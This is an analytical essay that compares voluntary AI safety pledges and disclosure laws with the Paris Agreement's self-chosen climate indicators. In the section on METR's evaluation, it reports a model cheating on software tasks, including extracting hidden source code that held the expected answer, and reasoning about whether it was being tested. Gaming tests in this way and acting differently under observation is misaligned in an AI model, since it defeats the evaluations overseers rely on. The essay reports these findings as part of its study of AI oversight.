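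The third layer addresses a gap in the 2023 text by having each company promise to bring in an auditor. But Business Standard's *Tech companies to police AI amid calls for global regulations* points out that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. Six auditors could each apply a different standard, at least until the companies agree on the best practices they have promised to discuss. Under the fourth layer, the auditor's findings go to the board, but none of the four layers requires companies to share them with the public or a regulator.

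Trump signed the accord, but it places duties only on the companies. In June he had ordered a system, also voluntary, for government review of frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). None of the pledges from 2023 to 2026 described here commits a state to a measurable safety outcome, such as halving the number of serious AI incidents by a given year.

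### Four kinds of measure

Companies now use four main kinds of measure to show what they are doing about safety.

Capability thresholds are the most specific pledges. Anthropic's scaling policy, one of the first safety frameworks, included a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. In May 2025 the company applied stronger safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explains that Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out. Anthropic wrote the threshold, chose the tests and made the decision. Outside experts contributed to some of the testing but had no power to overrule the company. Anthropic deserves credit for its caution, but the case also shows that it can be hard even for the company that set a threshold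 to tell whether a model has crossed it.

Process steps are the most common measure, and they make up almost all of the 2023 commitments and the 2026 accord. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, for example, describes evaluations at defined intervals to detect warning signs. An outsider can check that an evaluation took place if the company publishes the results. But a company can complete every step and still release a dangerous model, much as a country can carry out all its listed policies while its emissions rise.

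Few companies have said how much money, staff or computing power they will devote to safety. OpenAI did in July 2023, when it promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Because it had an amount and a deadline, this was about as close to a climate target as any AI pledge has come. But OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had, so outsiders could not calculate its progress. The company disbanded the team doing this research in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised share. The OECD's questionnaire asks companies to describe their safety research, but not to say how much money, staff or computing power they devote to it. It does invite them to estimate the cost of their compliance work.

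Incident reports are the only one of the four measures that counts actual harm. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers, whom it assessed to be a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its coding tool to try to break into about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic detected the campaign, investigated it and decided what to publish. The number of incidents a company reports depends on how hard it looks, so a low number can mean safe models or poor detection.

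### How far companies have kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the 2023 commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a scoring rubric and applied it to the public disclosures of 16 companies, the original 15 and Apple, which joined in 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

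The 11 scores of zero for protecting model weights are the weakest part of the evidence. Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had published, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences in detail to possible thieves, so some of the 11 may have protected their weights well. The other five must have averaged about 54 per cent, so the low average for the whole group mostly reflects missing information. Wang and colleagues counted missing information as failure, whereas the climate secretariat set aside the countries it could not assess. Counting it as failure gives companies a reason to disclose more, but a score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise.

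The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also grades companies on things they never promised. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received the best overall grade, a C+. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people. The institute chose the indicators and campaigns for tighter limits on AI, so a company could fairly ask whether another body would have chosen the same ones. After the previous edition, in July 2025, Google DeepMind objected that the assessment did not take all of its safety work into account.

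The objection may well be true, but outsiders cannot test it unless the company publishes the missing work. Both studies chose one set of measures and applied it to every company, which the companies' own reports do not do. The studies could do this only by scoring documents and procedures, which every company has in some form. Neither study measures how much safer any model became.

### Anthropic's rewrite of its own policy

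Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The policy's central promise was to pause the training of more powerful models if the company's safeguards fell behind their capabilities. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic introduced a third version, rewritten around published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause in such cases if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

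Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The argument has some merit, because if the most cautious company stops and the others do not, they will keep advancing the technology and it will lose its influence over how they build it. The roadmaps and risk reports may also give outsiders more to read than the old policy did.

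The newsletter Transformer covered the change under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Critics have a strong point, because a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the developer, and the new policy releases Anthropic from its promise when competition is close. The policy now resembles a climate pledge that is entirely conditional, because Anthropic doesn't have to pause unless it has a significant lead, and it judges for itself whether it does.

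The Seoul text allows such a change as long as the company publishes its new approach and the reasons for it. AI developers have accepted no rule like the Paris Agreement's requirement that each new pledge go further than the last. Governments can argue over whether a particular pledge meets that requirement, but a government that openly promises less is at odds with the treaty.

### Where the law requires reports

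Some governments have started to turn parts of these pledges into legal duties. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes such a risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold determines which developers have these duties but does not measure how safe their models are.

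California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that they write themselves. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. A developer that fails to follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, whereas the Paris Agreement has no penalty for a country that misses its own climate target. But a developer can still rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

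New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Audit requirements are less advanced. A 2024 California bill would have required a yearly independent audit, but the governor vetoed it, and lawmakers left the requirement out of the act that followed. A developer in California that brings in an outside auditor therefore does so under a voluntary promise, such as the White House accord, and chooses the auditor itself.

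## Whether self-chosen indicators suit AI safety pledges

An AI developer that publishes its own safety framework is doing roughly what a government does when it submits a climate pledge. The Paris reporting rules require the government to define an indicator and publish its starting and latest values, but the OECD's questionnaire for AI companies requires neither a starting value nor a target. Several writers want AI governance to borrow more from the Paris Agreement, but others think it is the wrong treaty to copy.

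### What the method could do for AI

Pledgers are more willing to sign when they can set their own terms. According to Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, this freedom probably helped the Agreement reach over 190 Parties, while Kyoto's jointly negotiated targets probably put off some countries, including the United States. Similarly, 16 AI companies at Seoul accepted commitments that let each set its own risk thresholds, while the 27 nations that promised to set shared thresholds did not agree on any there.

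A common deadline also seems to work when commitments are voluntary. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, lists frameworks that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 published around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the deadline set at the Seoul summit. He considers voluntary commitments a better starting point than readers might think, though he expects stronger measures will be necessary soon.

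Paris-style tables would make these frameworks more precise. A company would have to write down what it counts as a serious incident, or how much progress it had made by a given date, and anyone could compare each report with the previous one. If Thailand had not been required to publish its reference point, readers could not see that it compared its 2022 emissions with a baseline for 2030.

Measures can also improve quickly when no treaty has fixed them. The research group Epoch AI pointed out in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) that forecasts of AI progress rely on what is easy to measure rather than on how close AI is to doing AI research. By September Anthropic had published a rating of its own research on Epoch AI's automation scale. Negotiators who had settled on a test in 2024 would probably regret it by now. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce the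 results of published research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a success rate of roughly 20 per cent in 2024 and says that models had saturated the test fifteen months later.

### Proposals for a Paris-style agreement

Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, makes the most direct proposal. In *What AI Governance Demands* (2026), which Pearls and Irritations republished as *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, she calls for a framework broader than national regulation and more flexible than a classic treaty. She praises the Paris Agreement for its voluntary commitments, mutual pressure and regular updates, and would add testing, limits and verification from nuclear arms control. Her agreement would include common definitions of frontier models, mandatory incident reporting, shared evaluation standards, and political bodies able to impose consequences on those who ignore their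 commitments.

Others would copy the Agreement's legal form. *Towards A Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From The Paris Agreement* (2026) supports extending its hybrid structure to AI, provided governments phase it in and make allowances for developing countries. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, argue for a framework convention, a broad treaty that governments fill in over time. Theirs would impose specific duties only where states already agree. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a single framework with annexes that governments would negotiate, including a common way to evaluate frontier models.

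Palacio and the NYU centre would keep the Agreement's flexibility or its framework structure, but neither would let each participant choose its own indicators. Their position on this is closer to that of the developed countries that wanted comparable reports in 2018 than to the rules governments adopted.

### The case against

Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, objects to the whole Paris model. Governments needed 21 annual conferences to reach a climate agreement whose central emission cuts are not binding, and he thinks AI will develop too fast for them to repeat that process. He wants governments to begin work on binding, enforceable agreements now, so that a draft exists if severe risks become concrete. His history supports this conclusion less than he suggests, because he also calls the Kyoto Protocol a failure, and Kyoto was binding. The United States never ratified it, so the record shows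 the limits of strict treaties as clearly as those of loose ones.

Harvard International Review adds that a government facing no penalty may promise little, and that concern for its own record may keep it from criticizing others. Rival AI companies might criticize one another more readily than governments do, but each would know that its own safety record would be criticized next.

The objection most relevant to indicators is that nobody could compare or check them. Suppose one developer counts hours of red-teaming, another counts safety staff and a third counts serious incidents, and all three report progress. Even if each report is accurate, a reader can't tell which company is safest or whether the three together have become more dangerous. A reader assessing Guyana's climate progress can at least look at its emissions as well as its staff count.

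Wide membership, the main benefit of the Paris method, also matters less in AI. Emissions come from almost every country, whereas Perlo notes that a few nations, mainly the United States and China, control the most advanced computing resources. An AI agreement signed by a hundred governments could have little effect if the leading developers stayed out. This concentration should make common measures easier to negotiate, because half a dozen companies need to agree instead of 195 Parties. According to Harvard International Review, it is doubtful that the two leading states want to agree on such measures, since each may be less willing to restrain itself on AI than on climate.

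Some critics of voluntary pledges would prioritise limits over reporting. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft treaty text that would postpone AI systems far more capable than people, potentially for decades. Other proposals use computing power as the common unit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which developers above a threshold of computing power would face audits of their models, information security and governance. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests measures including an international agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy and reports on how data centres use their machines.

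### No inventory behind the indicator

A climate inventory uses agreed factors, such as the carbon dioxide from a tonne of coal, to convert activity into an amount of harm. AI has activity data too, such as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, but nobody has a factor for converting them into an amount of danger. Two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in what they do and in how well their developers guard them.

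The closest thing to a common unit of capability is probably the time horizon published by METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models. It measures how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In June METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, to score better. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

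The estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts.

| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest of METR's three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest. By comparison, including or excluding forests changes the emissions growth of 81 Parties by 3 percentage points. METR does not regard any of its estimates as robust. It still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

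Suppose a company had pledged to stop at 40 hours. It could cite METR's figure of 11.3 hours and carry on, while a critic cited METR's figure of 71 hours and accused it of breaking its word. Whether the company had kept its pledge would depend on the accounting rule, and AI has no body like the IPCC whose methods everyone has agreed to use. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats, so two careful laboratories could get different results from the same model.

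Reference points are also less stable. In January METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition or estimated human completion time of 53 others. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had good reason to make these changes, but a developer that had chosen a time horizon as its indicator would have had to decide whether to restate its starting value. Countries face this problem with inventories too, but they can recalculate their 2005 emissions from old fuel records. A developer can only remeasure an old model if it still has the model and someone runs the new tests on it.

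Outside data on AI companies are the scarcest of all. UNEP could assess India without India's transparency report because other sources describe the Indian economy. Anthropic says public tests can't show how far AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside the companies. METR got some inside access to GPT-5.6 Sol, under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR states that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

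### Tests that a model can recognise

Climate statistics have an advantage over AI safety tests because coal emits the same amount of carbon dioxide whether or not an inspector is watching. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently when it isn't, in which case its score reflects only its behaviour in tests.

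A fall in a country's reported emissions is good news unless the inventory is wrong, but a fall in detected cheating could mean that a developer has trained either a more honest model or one that hides its cheating better. METR found it reassuring that the model's cheating and its concealment of misbehaviour were fairly overt, because OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour and would presumably catch worse. If future models showed much less of it, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks that nobody can tell from ordinary tests before release whether a model is more honest or just better at hiding, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

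This evidence comes from one evaluation of one model, and it doesn't show that test scores in general are worthless. METR did detect the behaviour, and OpenAI passed on incidents from its internal use. But a self-chosen test score still needs an account of how the developer looked for evasion, and the climate tables contain nothing equivalent.

### A structured summary for an invented pledge

Many AI researchers and officials want to know how much AI research is now automated. Experts at a workshop described in *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concluded that increasingly automated AI research is a potential source of major strategic surprise. A developer might therefore promise to limit this automation.

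Anthropic has published an index that could track such a promise. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Epoch AI's scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic's model Claude led under 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August.

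IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned each task an automation level.

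Suppose a developer with the same figures pledges that AI will lead no more than 30 per cent of its AI research until the end of 2027. The table shows the summary it would report under the Paris rules. The pledge is hypothetical, but the measurements are Anthropic's.

| Cell | Entry | Can the developer fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of AI research that AI leads (AL4 or above) | Yes |
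| Relation to the pledge | The same quantity | Yes |
| Definition of "leads" | AI does most of the task and a person supervises | Yes, though the borderline is a matter of judgment |
| Definition of "AI research" | The developer's own list of tasks | Only for itself; a rival's list may differ |
| Reference point | Under 1%, February 2026 | Only as an upper bound |
| Effect of any recalculation | | No; nobody has agreed when or how to recalculate |
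| Method | Its own model rates the tasks | Yes, but with no agreed method to cite |
| Latest value | 26%, August 2026 | Yes |
| Target level and year | At most 30%, until the end of 2027 | Yes |
| Total in a common unit, like the row for emissions | | No; no such unit exists |
| Verdict | Within the limit | Yes, by its own judgment |

Most of the cells can be filled, which counts in favor of the Paris method. An outsider would learn much more from this table than from a promise to develop AI responsibly. But the empty cells are the ones that, in a climate report, let a reader check the report against other information.

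The verdict is also weaker than it looks. With 1 per cent as the reference point, the progress formula gives 25 ÷ 29, or 0.86, which treats using up the limit as progress. For fixed-level pledges, the climate secretariat avoids this by comparing the latest value only with the target, and the developer passes that test. But the share rose by at least 25 points in six months, which is more than 4 points a month. At that pace it would have crossed 30 per cent about a month after the measurement, and a report every two years would miss the crossing.

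A pledge to stay below the trend would be even easier to meet. A baseline that extended those 25 points every six months would reach 76 per cent in August 2027. The developer could let AI lead 70 per cent of its research that month and report success, just as countries with baseline pledges can report success while their emissions grow.

The developer could also choose a different level on the scale. In August 2026 AI worked fully autonomously on none of the research that Anthropic measured, led 26 per cent of it, and at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent. Depending on the level chosen, the company would be far inside, just inside or far over a limit of 30 per cent. If every task counts equally, a developer could lower its share without changing any existing work. If AI led 26 of 100 tasks, adding 30 small tasks for people to do would bring the share down to 20 per cent.

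Developers would also have to decide what an indicator covers. By Anthropic's figures, safety work took about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research in a sample week in July, and about 12 per cent of the part used for AI-driven research. A cap on AI-driven research would therefore also restrict some safety work unless the developer exempted it, and then the developer would have to say which projects count as safety. Countries have a similar argument over how to count forests in their climate targets.

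The rater is the hardest problem. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's acknowledgement that the field has no standard methods and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. When the developer releases a new model, both the work being rated and the model that rates it may change. A rise in Claude's share from 26 to 35 per cent could then reflect more automation or a more lenient rating model.

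### A small common core

Most Parties to the Paris Agreement must list the emissions their pledges cover, in addition to reporting on indicators they choose themselves. AI developers could likewise choose their own indicators and report a few common figures beside them. Three candidates for these common figures come up most often in the proposals and laws.

Of the possible indicators, a count of serious incidents is the closest to actual harm, but it is hard to decide what to count. In August, Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents, or over 21,000 actions in the month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for automated review, and staff saw about 50 of them. Depending on the definition, the company had tens of thousands of incidents or a few. A low count can also mean poor detection,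 so developers could also report the share of agent activity they monitor. Even then, the count would not help much with the gravest risks, because a company can go for years without a catastrophe and still be running a high chance of one.

Standard tests would let readers compare models directly. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a group of scientists and policy experts, makes a related proposal in its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Governments would harmonise companies' voluntary policies by setting early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be near an agreed red line. METR's work illustrates the objections to standard tests. Models outgrow tests and sometimes recognise them, and a developer that knows the common test can train for it. A body that kept some tasks secret and replaced them regularly could limit these problems,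 but results would be less comparable over time.

Computing power is the easiest to measure from outside, since chips and data centres are physical and use a lot of electricity. It would show how much activity there is and which developers need the closest scrutiny. It fails as a measure of safety, because a developer that doubled its safety testing would use more of it. The share of computing power devoted to safety is no better on its own. Anthropic calls its own figures of 6 and 12 per cent conservative and warns that some safety research depends more on people's expertise than on computing.

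The figures in this core don't add up to a total risk the way tonnes of greenhouse gas add up to warming. The core would still make it harder for a company to pick only the measure that makes it look good. Villalobos and Maas would start with duties that states already agree on. Incident reporting looks like the best place to start, because the European Union and California already require it.

### Independent measurement

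A common figure is of little use if only the company produces it. Anthropic believes that any frontier developer could reproduce its index with the developer's own data and a third-party validator, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. It also plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. In the invented summary, an outside evaluator could re-rate a random sample of the tasks and publish how often it disagreed with the company's model.

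Under the Paris rules, reviewers can ask a country to explain its choice of indicator but cannot say that it is the wrong one. Outside evaluators of AI developers have already gone further. In May METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used, and METR thought the sample, the coarse questions and the framing made the results weak evidence of the overall level of risk. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic's September index does at least measure partial automation.

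The objections are mostly about access. Developers have commercial and security reasons to protect their internal data, and an evaluator who works inside a company under contract depends on that company's goodwill. METR thinks it reasonable for developers to check reports for leaked secrets, and considers the OpenAI evaluation a useful trial of methods. A law could give evaluators the right to publish their conclusions while letting the company remove technical details. This would address evaluators' dependence on the company better than another voluntary promise. It would not increase the number of people able to do the work, and the delay in Ghana's climate review shows how long a finding can be held up when reviewers are short of time.

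### Restating a reference point

Developers will have to change their measures more often than countries do, so they need a rule for making changes. The simplest rule would be to publish the old and new measures side by side for at least one report and explain the difference. In the invented pledge, suppose a new rating model puts the August share at 20 per cent instead of 26. The gap between the share and the 30 per cent limit would grow from 4 points to 10, even though the developer did nothing. If the developer restated the limit in the same proportion, the new limit would be about 23 per cent (30 × 20 ÷ 26) and the pledge would be as demanding as before.

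Proportional scaling assumes that the old method was wrong by the same factor at every level, which may be false. A stricter judge might reject many borderline cases at 20 per cent and hardly any at 60. Parallel measurement also costs more, and it becomes impossible once every new model gets nearly full marks on the old test. The developer could then only start a new series and explain why. Rules for restating can stop a company from quietly loosening a pledge, but they can't provide the decades of continuous data that a climate inventory has.

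### The closer comparison is a pledge made of policies

Most AI pledges made since 2023 promise actions, such as testing a model or appointing an auditor. They resemble the few climate pledges that consist of policies much more closely than they resemble the European Union's emissions target. The record on those policy pledges is discouraging, because the secretariat relied on the countries' own descriptions of their progress. Outsiders can at least check those countries' inventories to see whether emissions are still rising.

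The comparison does suggest what an action pledge needs for a report on it to be useful. A developer that promises to test its major models before release could report how many it released that year, how many an outside team tested, and how long the testers had. Customers and journalists can check the first number because releases are public. They can't do the same for models that a company uses only internally, where much of the activity now takes place. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.
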